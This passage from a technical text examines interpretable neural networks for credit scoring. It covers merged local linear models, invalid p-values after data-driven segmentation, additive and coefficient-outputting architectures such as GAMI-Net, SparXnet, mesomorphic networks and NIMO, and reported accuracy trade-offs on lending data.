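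Because of this jump, the prediction falls as x₁ rises past 1, even though both formulas in the example have positive coefficients for x₁. The earlier proof that positive coefficients everywhere make the output increasing doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the output doesn't jump at borders. A validator of a merged credit model therefore has to check for jumps at the borders as well as check the coefficients. Flattening avoids jumps because it produces a ReLU network, which is continuous.

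Merged segments also aren't always convex. The points (1.2, 0.4) and (0, 2.2) are both in the example's merged segment, but their midpoint, (0.6, 1.3), isn't. An applicant whose data lie between those of two people in a segment may therefore get a different formula from theirs.

After merging, the lender still needs the original network to decide which formula applies. In the home-lending case, a new loan passes through the ten neurons, and a lookup table assigns its activation pattern to one of the three segments. If the pattern isn't in the table, the algorithm treats the loan's data as the centre of a new region and finds the nearest listed local models. Two loans with the same unlisted pattern could therefore end up in different segments.

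As in the *Titanic* example, the formula also doesn't explain why an applicant is in her segment. An applicant in the weak segment may have a high risk score mainly because of the low credit score and large loan that put her there, even though the segment's formula gives the most weight to late payments.

Cheng and colleagues provide a readable alternative to REALM's lookup table. They first train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the deep one, so that there are fewer patterns to group. They then cluster the patterns rather than the coefficients, and fit a linear model with an L1 penalty in each group. A logistic regression, which they call the gate, predicts an input's group from its features. The gate's coefficients show which features put an applicant in one group instead of another.

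The gate works well when the groups are few and simple. It recovered 30 groups almost perfectly on data about forest types (AUC 1.000), but its AUC was only 0.738 with 150 groups on California house prices, so many of its explanations there would describe the wrong group.

A variant of REALM replaces the network with the gate and refits the linear models to match. Across six data sets, this worsened the results by at most 1.6% and slightly improved them on two. The gate's weights change gradually with the inputs, so the predictions do too. But each prediction is now a weighted average of several linear models' outputs, and changing an input also changes the weights. A coefficient therefore no longer gives the full effect of changing an input, although one model usually has most of the weight.

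Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the grouping alone would predict as well, by replacing each linear model with its group's average outcome. Predictions got worse on all six data sets. The same test on the home-lending segments would show how much the three formulas improve predictions beyond the network's sorting of borrowers.

### P-values on merged segments

Merged segments usually contain enough examples for ordinary statistics, so Sudjianto and colleagues attach standard errors, p-values and confidence intervals to their coefficients. For a regression problem, the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients is

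σ̂²(XᵀX)⁻¹

where X holds the segment's inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, and σ̂² is the estimated variance of the errors. For logistic regression it is (XᵀWX)⁻¹, where W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each example. The square root of a diagonal entry is the standard error of that coefficient, and the test divides the coefficient by it. In the largest merged segment of the circles data, x₁ has a coefficient of 4.36 and a standard error of 0.80. The ratio is 5.48, far above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

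These formulas assume that the analyst chose the segment before seeing the outcomes. Here the network learned its regions from the outcomes, and the algorithm then grouped regions with similar slopes. The regression in step 5 tests those slopes on the same outcomes.

Suppose a feature has no effect, and a network has 20 regions of equal size whose slopes for that feature are due to chance, each with a standard error of 1. About ten of the slopes will be positive, and those will average about 0.8. Clustering by slope tends to put the positive slopes in one segment and the negative ones in another. The regression for the first segment then gives a slope of about 0.8 with a stated standard error of 1/√10 = 0.32, and so a p-value of about 0.01. The regression for the second segment gives an equally significant negative effect.

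Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured the size of the problem in two similar settings, estimating the average outcome in a region chosen by a regression tree and estimating the difference between two clusters found in the data. They simulated 2,000 data sets at each of three signal strengths and counted how often a standard 90% confidence interval contained the true value. The table shows the results.

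| Signal | Region of a regression tree | Difference between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 37.0% |
| Medium | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Strong | 91.0% | 90.6% |

When the signal is strong, the procedure finds nearly the same groups whatever the noise, so the selection has little effect on the p-values. This is probably true for the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. The p-values are least reliable for weak features, which are the ones a validator would want to test. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm splits one true group in two. The halves have very different averages in the sample, although their population averages are equal.

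A held-out sample would fix this. The lender sets aside some loans, then trains the network and merges its regions on the rest. It assigns the held-out loans to the finished segments and fits a new regression in each. Because the held-out outcomes had no influence on the segments, the usual p-values are valid again if the regression's other assumptions hold. The new regressions should have no penalty, because the standard formulas don't account for the shrinkage a penalty causes.

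The split has to keep all the records of one loan together, because the two parts must be independent. Sudjianto and Zhang split the home-lending data by loan because the data contain repeated observations of the same loans. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) makes the same point about grouped data in general. Repeated records also make the ordinary standard errors within the held-out sample wrong, usually too small, so the lender would need standard errors that account for the repetition.

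Holding out data reduces statistical power, especially in small segments. Of 2,000 held-out loans, about 67 would belong to the strong borrowers if the proportions stayed the same, and only about ten of those would be defaults, far too few to test 55 coefficients. The results also apply only to the segments found in the training part, and splitting the data gives a different clustering from the one the full data would produce (*Selective inference after convex clustering with ℓ1 penalization*, 2023). A bank that retrained on all its loans after the test would have new segments and no valid p-values for them.

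Some methods use all the data for both steps and compare the result only with data sets that would have led to the same selection. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) does this for the type of clustering used in merging, but it tests differences between cluster averages and assumes that the noise variance is known. Applying the idea to a merged network would require working out which other outcomes would have led gradient descent to the same regions, and there is no simple formula for that.

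## Restricting the architecture: additive networks and networks that output coefficients

Penalties and merging both start from a fully connected network, in which any input may interact with any other. A modeller can rule out most of these interactions before training by choosing a more restricted network. An additive network sends its inputs through separate small networks and adds up the results, so a reader can plot each part. Another kind of network outputs coefficients, which the model multiplies by the inputs. This looks even more like a linear regression than a ReLU network does, but its coefficients can mislead because they may change whenever the inputs do. A coefficient therefore may not give the effect of a small change in its input, as it does within a linear region of a ReLU network.

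### Adding up curves

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, describe an additive network now known as ExNN. Its score is

η = μ + β₁h₁(w₁·x) + … + β_k h_k(w_k·x)

Each w_j·x is a projection, which means a weighted sum of the inputs. A small network with one input and one output turns the projection into a curve h_j, and β_j sets how much that curve counts. Statisticians have used this form since 1981 under the name projection pursuit regression, but they usually regard it as uninterpretable, because the projections can mix all the inputs and overlap with one another. The team therefore adds three constraints:

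- **Sparsity.** L1 limits on the projection weights and on the β's leave few inputs in each projection and few curves in the model.
- **Orthogonality.** The weight lists of any two projections must be at right angles, so no two projections can be the same or nearly the same.
- **Smoothness.** A penalty on the average squared second derivative of each curve discourages wiggles.

The network also rescales every curve to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Without this step, a curve could double while its β halved, so the β's would not measure importance.

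Even with these constraints, two different sets of curves can describe the same function. For example, x₁ equals ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂), so it can appear as one straight line or as two straight lines on orthogonal projections. Yang and colleagues prove that the description is unique if at most one curve is a straight line and no two quadratic curves have the same coefficient.

Projections with orthogonal weights can still be correlated in the data. For example, a projection that uses only floor area is orthogonal to one that uses only the number of rooms, but the two are correlated and cause the same problems as correlated predictors in a linear regression. Exact orthogonality is therefore a strict constraint with limited benefit. Sudjianto and Zhang ask only for near-orthogonality in their general list of constraints.

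The smoothness penalty also conflicts with ReLU. A curve from a ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bends, where it doesn't exist. The penalty would therefore be zero however jagged the curve was. ExNN needs smooth activation functions instead, so it has no exact local linear models, and readers interpret it from a few plotted curves.

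### Main effects and selected pairs

A projection such as 0.6 × income + 0.8 × missed payments is hard to explain to anyone. In *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020), the same team dropped the projections and gave each curve a single input. It then added surfaces for selected pairs of inputs:

η = μ + Σ h_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

The h's are the main effects, the f's are the interactions, and a separate small network computes each one. A reader can plot a main effect as a curve and an interaction as a heat map. But the model can't represent a three-way effect, such as missed payments mattering more only when the balance is high and income is low.

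If the small networks use ReLU, the whole model is still piecewise linear, and a modeller could unwrap it into local linear models, but there would be little point. Ten curves with five bends each divide the input space into up to 6¹⁰ regions (about 60 million), and a reader can work out the formula in any of them from the ten curves.

Training has three stages:

1. Train all the main effects, rank them by how much they vary over the data, and drop those that don't noticeably improve predictions on held-out data.
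2. Rank the candidate pairs by how well small decision trees on each pair predict the remaining errors. Train networks for the top pairs and drop the unimportant ones.
3. Fine-tune everything that is left.

Dropping unimportant effects makes the model sparse. The second stage also follows a heredity rule, which admits a pair only if at least one of its inputs has a main effect in the model. With 35 inputs there are 595 pairs, and if five main effects survive the first stage, the rule leaves 160 to test. The rule can exclude a pair that matters. For example, if the outcome is x₁x₂ and the two inputs are independent with mean zero, neither has a main effect. The first stage would drop both inputs, so the second stage would never test the pair.

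The third constraint, marginal clarity, concerns whether an effect appears as a main effect or within an interaction. The function 2x₁ + x₁x₂ can be split into a main effect of 2x₁ and an interaction of x₁x₂, or into a main effect of 3x₁ and an interaction of x₁x₂ − x₁. The predictions are the same, but the plots of x₁ differ. GAMI-Net adds a penalty equal to the absolute value of the average product of the main effect h_j and the interaction f_jk over the training data. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the penalty is 0 for the first version and 3 for the second, so training favours the first.

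The penalty would also be zero if the main effect were zero and the interaction were 2x₁ + x₁x₂. This outcome is unlikely because the main effects are trained first and fit as much of the data as they can before the interactions are trained.

Main effects are easy to list in a rejection letter. Each curve averages zero over the data, so its value for an applicant is a contribution relative to the average applicant. But an interaction's contribution belongs to two features at once, so the lender has to decide how to list it.

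### Limiting the number of features

L1 penalties control the number of features only indirectly, through a strength the modeller has to tune. *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees* (Ledent and Liu, 2025) instead lets the modeller set a maximum, K. Its network, SparXnet, has K pathways, each of which selects one input, passes it through its own small network, and adds the result to the score.

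Gradient descent can't make an all-or-nothing choice between inputs, so each pathway starts with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

W_u = exp(w_u/τ) / Σ_v exp(w_v/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the selection concentrates on one input. For three inputs with w = (2, 0, 0), a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first input a weight of almost exactly 1. Ledent and Liu start with a high temperature, so that a pathway doesn't settle on the wrong input too early, and lower it to 1% of its initial value during training.

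In a simulated test with one relevant input and two irrelevant ones, the pathway gave the relevant input a weight of 0.9999995. SparXnet's mean squared error on test data was 0.005, compared with 0.033 for a fully connected network. With five irrelevant inputs, its error stayed at 0.005, while the fully connected network's averaged 0.42 and varied widely between runs. Ledent and Liu also prove that the number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to K, but only logarithmically with the number of available inputs.

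The finished model doesn't always use exactly K features. Two pathways can select the same input, which probably explains why SparXnet with eight pathways found slightly fewer of the real inputs than an L1-penalised regression in another simulation. Ledent and Liu also warn that the softmax may not concentrate its weight on one input, in which case a pathway keeps mixing several inputs and the limit no longer holds. Because each pathway has one input, the model contains no interactions.

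On credit data, a model with six pathways produced readable curves. The predicted risk rose sharply for loans with an interest rate above 20%. As income increased, the predicted risk fell steadily, levelled off among middle earners, then dropped again among the highest earners. The interest-rate curve needs careful interpretation because lenders usually set the rate according to their own view of the risk. Ledent and Liu call the plotted model's AUC of 0.82 comparable to the alternatives, but every alternative in their results has an AUC of at least 0.849. The plotted model also performed worse than SparXnet's own average on this data, which is 0.910.

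### Coefficients that are not slopes

An additive network gives up some interactions to stay readable. A network that outputs coefficients seems to avoid this sacrifice. The coefficients of a linear regression are fixed numbers, but here a network of any size calculates new ones for each input:

f(x) = θ(x)·x

The prediction is still a sum of coefficients times inputs, so it looks like a regression with its own coefficients for each applicant. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) propose this form in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, but point out that, without further constraints, it is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

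Take a single input and let θ(x) = x. The prediction is x². At x = 3 the stated coefficient is 3 and the prediction is 9, which is correct. A reader would expect an increase of 0.1 in x to raise the prediction by 0.3. It actually rises by 0.61, because the slope of x² at 3 is 6. The coefficient misses half the effect because it changes along with x. In general, the slope is

∇f(x) = θ(x) + Σ x_i ∇θ_i(x)

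and the stated coefficients leave out the second part.

If the network also outputs an intercept that depends on x, the coefficients can be anything. For example, x² can also be written as −5x + (x² + 5x). The coefficient, −5, has the wrong sign for every positive x, because x² increases there. Golden's frozen maps for language models have the same weakness.

In a ReLU network, the coefficients are constant within each region, so the second part of the slope is zero and coefficient and slope are equal. This no longer holds in general when a ReLU network is used to calculate θ(x). Within a region, θ(x) is then a linear function of x, and multiplying it by x makes the prediction quadratic, as in the example θ(x) = x.

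### Pulling the coefficients towards the slope

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty for the difference between the two. When the coefficients multiply the raw inputs, it is

λ ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

For x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the coefficient is 3, so the difference is 3. The formula for the slope implies that the penalty measures how fast the coefficients change, weighted by the size of the inputs. At x = 0.1 the difference is only 0.1, although the coefficient changes just as fast there. Standardised inputs are zero at their average, so the penalty does least to stabilise the explanations for applicants who are close to average on every feature.

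If a network has no intercept and its penalty is zero everywhere, its output must double whenever all its inputs double. A ReLU network without biases does this, but most useful functions don't, so in practice the penalty trades accuracy for agreement between coefficients and slopes. Allowing an intercept that varies with x removes this conflict but also weakens the penalty. For example, the function x² can then have a coefficient of 2x and an intercept of −x². The coefficient equals the slope at every point but also changes as fast as the slope, so two similar applicants can get quite different explanations.

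The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in the team's tests. On the MNIST digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On two tabular data sets, stronger penalties made the explanations more stable, and moderate ones sometimes improved the predictions. One of these sets contained the risk scores that a private company's algorithm, COMPAS, had assigned to criminal defendants. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show two defendants whose records differ only in race, and with the penalty the explanations for the two were consistent.

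They measured stability by searching near each input for the point where the coefficients change most relative to the distance from that input. Their networks did much better on this measure than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. However, a fixed list of coefficients would score perfectly, so stability is useful only if the coefficients also describe the model.

For images, the team replaces the pixels with a few learned "concepts", each illustrated by the training pictures in which it is strongest. One concept for handwritten digits seemed to represent diagonal strokes. Viewers can interpret a concept's coefficient only as well as they can interpret its pictures. Tabular credit data doesn't have this problem because its features are named.

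### How one coefficient can carry the whole prediction

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, use the same form without the slope penalty. They call their model "mesomorphic", a chemistry term for a phase between two others, because it is both deep and linear. For each example, a deep network outputs an intercept and one coefficient per feature. The loss includes an L1 penalty on those coefficients, whereas the L1 penalty described earlier acts on the network's own weights.

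The team presents its explanations as requiring no sacrifice in accuracy or speed. Across 35 data sets, the network's accuracy was not significantly different from that of a similar network without coefficients. On a census data set, the explanations took 0.02 seconds, compared with 565 seconds for SHAP on the comparable network.

The evidence that the coefficients describe the model is weaker. In a two-dimensional example, Kadra and colleagues took the formula for one point and applied it to the ten nearest points of each class. It classified 84% of them correctly on average, and 77% for the nearest 200. They regard this as accurate, but the network itself classified every point correctly, so all the errors come from applying one point's coefficients to nearby points.

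They also justify ranking features by coefficient times value, because this is how much the prediction would change if the feature were set to zero. That is true only if the coefficients stay fixed, but changing the feature changes them too. For example, a network that computes x₁x₂ can output the coefficients (x₂, 0), which give x₂ no importance, or (0, x₁), which give x₁ none. At (2, 4), both versions predict 8, and setting either input to zero makes both predictions zero. A lender could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for rejection depending on which version it used, even though both compute the same function.

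Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show that this can happen even when the true relationship is linear. Their example is y = x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (2, 4), where y is 14. The network could output the true coefficients, (1, 3), or load the whole prediction onto x₁ with (7, 0). They claim that the L1 penalty makes such a collapse more likely. Adding up the absolute coefficients gives a more complicated answer:

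| Coefficients at (2, 4) | Prediction | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 14 | 4 |
| (7, 0) | 14 | 7 |
| (0, 3.5) | 14 | 3.5 |

The penalty discourages the collapse in their example, since 7 is more than 4, but it favours a different one, in which only x₂ has a nonzero coefficient. The penalty for a given prediction is always smallest when the network uses only the largest input, because that input needs the smallest coefficient. Hammer and colleagues are therefore right about the direction of the effect, but their example shows the opposite. Strangely, an applicant with inputs of 2.0 and 1.9 would get x₁ as her only reason, while one with 1.9 and 2.0 would get x₂.

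When all the inputs are smaller than 1, which is common for standardised data, using the intercept incurs an even smaller penalty, because it acts like a coefficient on an input that always equals 1. This matches the team's simulation of y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise. At a test point with inputs of about −0.10 and −0.33, the true slopes are 0.67 and 0.90. The mesomorphic network output coefficients of −0.005 and 0.009 and put almost all of the prediction into the intercept. Its mean squared error over the test set was 0.0115, close to the lowest possible value of 0.01, but a reader would have concluded from its coefficients that neither input had any effect.

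The simulation doesn't prove that the L1 penalty caused the collapse, because every network tested had one. The coefficients also didn't collapse in every network with the penalty. At the same penalty strength, TabResNet, a more complex network, gave coefficients of 0.49 and 0.70 at that point, which are too small but have the right signs and order. Removing the L1 term wouldn't be a solution, because nothing would then steer the network towards the true coefficients.

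### Testing each formula on nearby points

Hammer and colleagues first consider penalising the squared difference between coefficients and slopes, which is nearly the penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use. They object that the slope of a deep network at a single point may reflect noise, and that training on slopes is slow because the software has to differentiate twice. They report no results for a network trained this way, so they don't test the objection.

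Their alternative, local fidelity regularisation, checks whether the formula for one example also works nearby:

1. Pick a neighbour of the example from the same class, or with a similar outcome if the outcome is a number.
2. Choose a random point on the line between the two.
3. Predict the outcome at that point twice, once with the full network and once with the original example's coefficients and intercept.
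4. Add the squared difference to the loss, averaged over several such points.

In the x² example, if the point is 3, its neighbour is 4 and the point chosen between them is 3.5, the network predicts 12.25. A coefficient of 3 with no intercept gives 10.5, a squared difference of 3.06, while a coefficient of 6 with an intercept of −9 gives 12, a squared difference of 0.06. The penalty therefore pushes the coefficient towards the slope without calculating the slope. For a ReLU network, the slope and its matching intercept would give a difference of exactly zero whenever both points lay in the same region.

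In the simulation above, the new penalty changed the coefficients at the test point to 0.66 and 0.91, close to the true slopes, and the error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118.

The team then used simulated benchmark data and measured "scaled infidelity", which they describe as the mean squared error of the local slopes. The table gives results for four kinds of network that output coefficients, each tested on two datasets, one smooth and one with sudden steps.

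| Network producing the coefficients | Smooth data, original | Smooth data, new penalty | Stepped data, original | Stepped data, new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabResNet | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected | 1.15 | 0.37 | 4.47 | 3.45 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.70 | 0.28 | 19.11 | 3.61 |
| NODE (tree-like) | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3.12 | 2.34 |

The penalty reduced infidelity every time, but the large gain for TabResNet on stepped data wasn't typical. With a fully connected network, most of the error remained. An improvement is expected because the penalty minimises something very close to infidelity during training. The benefit was less consistent on measures that compare the ranking of features with a known answer. For TabResNet, the correlation with the true ranking rose from 0.34 to 0.81 on stepped data, but on smooth data it was about zero with or without the penalty.

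Hammer and colleagues also report AUCs on seven real data sets. Adding the penalty to the original network raised the average from 0.808 to 0.818, with gains on five of the seven. The largest loss, from 0.787 to 0.752, came on a data set with 1,636 features, where the tuning procedure chose too strong a penalty. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 0.820 on the same data, though Hammer and colleagues describe their results as competitive with the best black-box models. On the one credit-risk data set, the penalised network and logistic regression both had an AUC of 0.784, so using thousands of individual formulas instead of one did not improve AUC.

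In lending, because the neighbours come from the same class, the penalty never tests a formula on the change from a borrower who defaulted to one who repaid, which is the kind of change a rejected applicant wants to know about. The penalty also doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. Formulas that divide an effect differently between two such features can pass the test equally well, and the L1 penalty then favours one that leaves a feature out.

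### Keeping one set of coefficients for everyone

Separate coefficients for each applicant give a reviewer no overview of the model. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, keep a single set, as in a linear regression, and let a neural network correct it:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j (1 + g_j(x₋ⱼ))

Here x₋ⱼ means all the inputs except x_j, and g_j is the correction for feature j. The inputs are standardised, so zero is the average, and the network subtracts its own output at zero so that every g_j(0) is zero. For an applicant who is average on every input, the corrections therefore vanish and β_j is exactly the slope for feature j, but this is guaranteed only at that one point.

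Training alternates between computing the best β's for the current network with a formula from penalised regression and adjusting the network by gradient descent. An L1-type penalty on the β's removes features that don't help.

Away from the average, the corrected coefficient β_j(1 + g_j) need not be the slope. Feature j can't appear in its own correction, but it can appear in the corrections of the others. Xu and colleagues include these extra terms in their formula for the slope, and their own toy example shows how much they can matter:

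y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁))

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the corrected coefficient of x₂ is −0.27, so someone relying on it would expect the output to fall slightly as x₂ increases. The output actually rises sharply, with a slope of about 30, because x₂ has a steep effect through the correction of x₁.

The corrections aren't unique either. The function 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ can be written as 2x₁(1 + x₂) + x₂ or as 2x₁ + x₂(1 + 2x₁), with β's of 2 and 1 in both cases. At (1, 1), the corrected coefficients are (4, 1) in the first version and (2, 3) in the second, while the true slopes are 4 and 3. NIMO therefore removes the ambiguity from the overview but not from the individual explanations. A lender could calculate the true slopes from the full formula instead.

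The guarantee for the β's requires the prediction to be a straight line in x_j when all the other inputs are average, so NIMO can't learn even x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Xu and colleagues confirm that it does badly on this function and that adding squared inputs by hand solves the problem. In credit scoring, risk may rise steeply with the first missed payment and then level off, and a modeller using NIMO would have to anticipate that shape. GAMI-Net can learn any curve for a single feature, but unlike NIMO it can't learn interactions among more than two features.

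On three simulated data sets with 200 training examples each, NIMO had much lower errors than the other methods. With five features, its mean squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.14 for a mesomorphic network and 3.16 for an L1-penalised linear regression. The simulated data were generated from linear terms with nonlinear corrections, a form that suits NIMO. On real data about diabetes and house prices, its errors were similar to those of the other methods.

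The average applicant may also be a poor reference point. If 60% of applicants own their homes, the average value of that input is 0.6, so the β's are the slopes for someone who can't exist. But the algebra works for any reference point, so a lender could shift the inputs to make zero stand for a real, typical applicant who only just passed. The β's would then be the exact slopes for that person.

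## What the constraints cost in accuracy

A lender that limits a network to ten local models, or to ten features, will want to know how many more borrowers the network will misjudge. The figures so far differ widely. Croce and colleagues' penalty nearly doubled the error on small photographs, while the constraints of Chu and colleagues lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on coats and pullovers. Each figure comes from one setting on one data set, which isn't enough to tell how much accuracy is generally lost by making a network simpler.

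### The trade-off as a curve

Plotting the best test performance that any model reaches at each level of simplicity shows how much accuracy the constraints lose. Simplicity can mean the number of local models, features or nonzero weights, and the choice matters because a model can be simple by one measure and complex by another. A logistic regression on 5,000 inputs has one local model but 5,000 weights, while the network that Sudjianto and colleagues fitted to a noisy wave had one feature but 64 local models.

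Tightening the constraint cannot improve the best achievable accuracy on the training data, because every network that meets the tighter constraint also meets the looser one. It can still improve accuracy on test data, since it may stop the network from fitting noise.

Most papers report only the setting that tuning selected. Suppose a penalised network has 30 local models and an AUC of 0.80, the same as without the penalty. That result doesn't show whether three local models would do just as well or whether the AUC would drop to 0.65 at ten. Tuning on validation accuracy also favours settings where simplifying the network loses little accuracy. A result from one method shows only that a certain accuracy is attainable with 30 local models, and another method might do better with the same number.

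### One hundred repetitions of merging

Sudjianto and colleagues repeated their comparison 100 times on each of their four public or simulated data sets, which reduces the influence of lucky runs. They measured test performance before merging, after merging and after flattening. They also trained a one-layer network of the same size as the flattened one from random starting weights. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. For the wave and the house prices, the measure is mean squared error, so lower is better.

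| Data set | Original network | Merged | Flattened | Same size, random start | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave (error) | 0.0486 (0.0356) | 0.0721 (0.0540) | 0.0839 (0.0323) | 0.3351 (0.1021) | 10.28 |
| Circles (AUC) | 0.9174 (0.0157) | 0.8720 (0.0288) | 0.8845 (0.0296) | 0.8280 (0.1387) | 9.38 |
| Boston housing (error) | 0.0074 (0.0027) | 0.0079 (0.0021) | 0.0087 (0.0031) | 0.0132 (0.0087) | 3.95 |
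| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.8002 (0.0091) | 0.8050 (0.0088) | 0.7962 (0.0107) | 0.7545 (0.1102) | 1.55 |

Repetition matters for the wave because many runs fitted it much less well than the single network described earlier. That network had a test error of 0.0117, while the average over 100 runs is four times as large.

The standard deviations describe the spread between single runs. An average of 100 independent runs has a standard error one tenth as large, so the losses on the wave and the circles are far too large to be chance. The change on Boston housing is about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. On FICO, merging raised the AUC by 0.0048, which is nearly four standard errors, but this overstates the certainty if the runs reuse the same 9,871 applicants, as repeated random splits do. A lender who compared the networks only once could easily find the original ahead, because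 0.0048 is about half a standard deviation.

Merging reduced accuracy most where the true function is curved. The earlier diagnostics showed that a single linear formula does no better than chance on the circles. The wave turns eight times between 0 and 1, which leaves about one straight line for each rise or fall. The two real data sets are much closer to linear, and a handful of formulas did about as well on them as the network. These are only four data sets, though, and the researchers designed the two curved ones to be difficult for a linear model.

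The drops in accuracy on the simulated data also overstate the effect of having only ten formulas. On the circles, noise limits even a perfect model to an AUC of about 0.92. By a rough calculation, a model with one linear function for each side of the ten-sided polygon described earlier would also reach about that AUC. The merged models reached 0.872 with nearly as many formulas. On the wave, one well-placed line for each rise and fall would have an error of about 0.02, including the noise, compared with 0.072 after merging. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the algorithm groups and refits the local models, and a better method could avoid it.

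The networks with random starting weights averaged an AUC of 0.7545 on FICO over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Those figures are almost exactly what would result if 15 runs had given every applicant the same score, which means an AUC of 0.5, and the rest had reached about 0.80. A network with one or two ReLU neurons can fail this way if its neurons are off for every applicant. The small network is probably accurate enough when training works, but training often fails. This supports Knauth's advice to train a large network and then simplify it.

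### Did the FICO data need a network?

The merged FICO models had an average of 1.55 formulas. Since no model can have fewer than one, at least 45 of the 100 runs must have ended with a single formula, which is a penalised logistic regression. Replacing the earlier network's 7,423 local models for these data with one or two slightly improved the predictions, so most of the differences between those local models must have been noise.

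Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that logistic regression is sufficient here, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The earlier network's AUC was noticeably higher on the training data than on the test data, a sign of overfitting, so beating it shows little. A risk that rises steeply and then levels off might show up in an additive model but disappear when the algorithm clusters thousands of noisy formulas. Ruling this out would require testing an additive model, boosted trees and a penalised network on the same data splits.

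The preprocessing may also have captured some of the nonlinearity that the network would otherwise have to learn. The 35 inputs were processed from FICO's raw data, and grouping a variable into bands lets even a linear model fit a nonlinear effect.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) disputes the common belief that complicated models are more accurate, and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She writes that when the data is structured and the modeller has preprocessed features that are meaningful to people, deep networks and boosted trees often perform no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules.

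One of her examples is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score for criminal defendants. It uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well.

Rudin also objects to the usual experiment, which compares several algorithms on a fixed data set. In real projects, interpretability raises accuracy because the analyst repeatedly reads the model, finds a mistake in the data or a missing feature, and trains again. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features.

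She adds that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. The merging results on the circles are open to this objection, since ten formulas chosen in another way would have lost almost no accuracy.

Researchers who build hybrid models start from the opposite view, that less interpretable models often predict better. Xu and colleagues motivate NIMO by noting that neural networks often outperform linear models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) credits boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, with improving predictions on tabular financial data. But with boosted trees, a regulator no longer gets a table of coefficients.

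These views conflict less than they seem to. Rudin says that a careful modeller can usually find *some* interpretable model that is at least as accurate as a network, and that it may be additive, or linear in better features. Her claim still allows a plain logistic regression to be less accurate than the network. It is hard to refute, because a failed attempt may only mean that the modeller didn't try hard enough. Using better features also moves some of the complexity out of the model and into the features. A scorecard with ten coefficients is easy to read only if its ten inputs are easy to understand, and an input that took a team three months to construct may not be.

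### Lending Club: an additive model against boosted trees

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used data from Lending Club, a former peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, which is closer to a lender's real situation than a random split. About 20% of the loans defaulted. With all 87 features, the AUCs were:

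| Model | Test AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.669 |
| Additive model (Explainable Boosting Machine) | 0.674 |

The Explainable Boosting Machine, which did best here, adds up one curve per feature, like GAMI-Net, but builds the curves from small trees instead of small networks. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by only 0.003, although Schwartz and colleagues call the advantage of boosted trees well established. They acknowledge that they didn't tune the models extensively, so a better-tuned XGBoost might have come first.

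They also plotted a curve close to the one defined above, ranking the features by their SHAP values in the XGBoost model and training additive models on the top few. Performance stopped improving substantially after about ten features. Separately, adding up to nine interactions between pairs of features improved the F1 score (a measure that combines missed defaults and false alarms) by at most 0.4%. On these data, a lender could drop most features and all interactions with almost no loss of performance.

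The feature count makes the simple model look slightly better than it is, because several of the ten features are categories of the same variable, such as renting a home and having a mortgage. The modeller also needed the black box to choose the features, but a reader can check the resulting model from ten plots.

Small gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot of money. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that machine learning's better predictions could lower a bank's regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

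### Eight credit data sets

A broader test comes from Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*. Their model adds a logistic regression and a neural network together on the scale of the score η:

η = β₀ + β·x + (output of the network)

Without a further constraint, the network could fit any linear effect itself and leave the coefficients meaningless. The team therefore regresses the outputs of the last hidden layer on the inputs and keeps only the residuals. The β's must then capture all linear effects, which removes the ambiguity found in networks that output coefficients.

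The table shows the test AUCs without the fairness penalty, which is the paper's other subject. The last column gives the share of the variation in findr's scores that comes from the coefficients.

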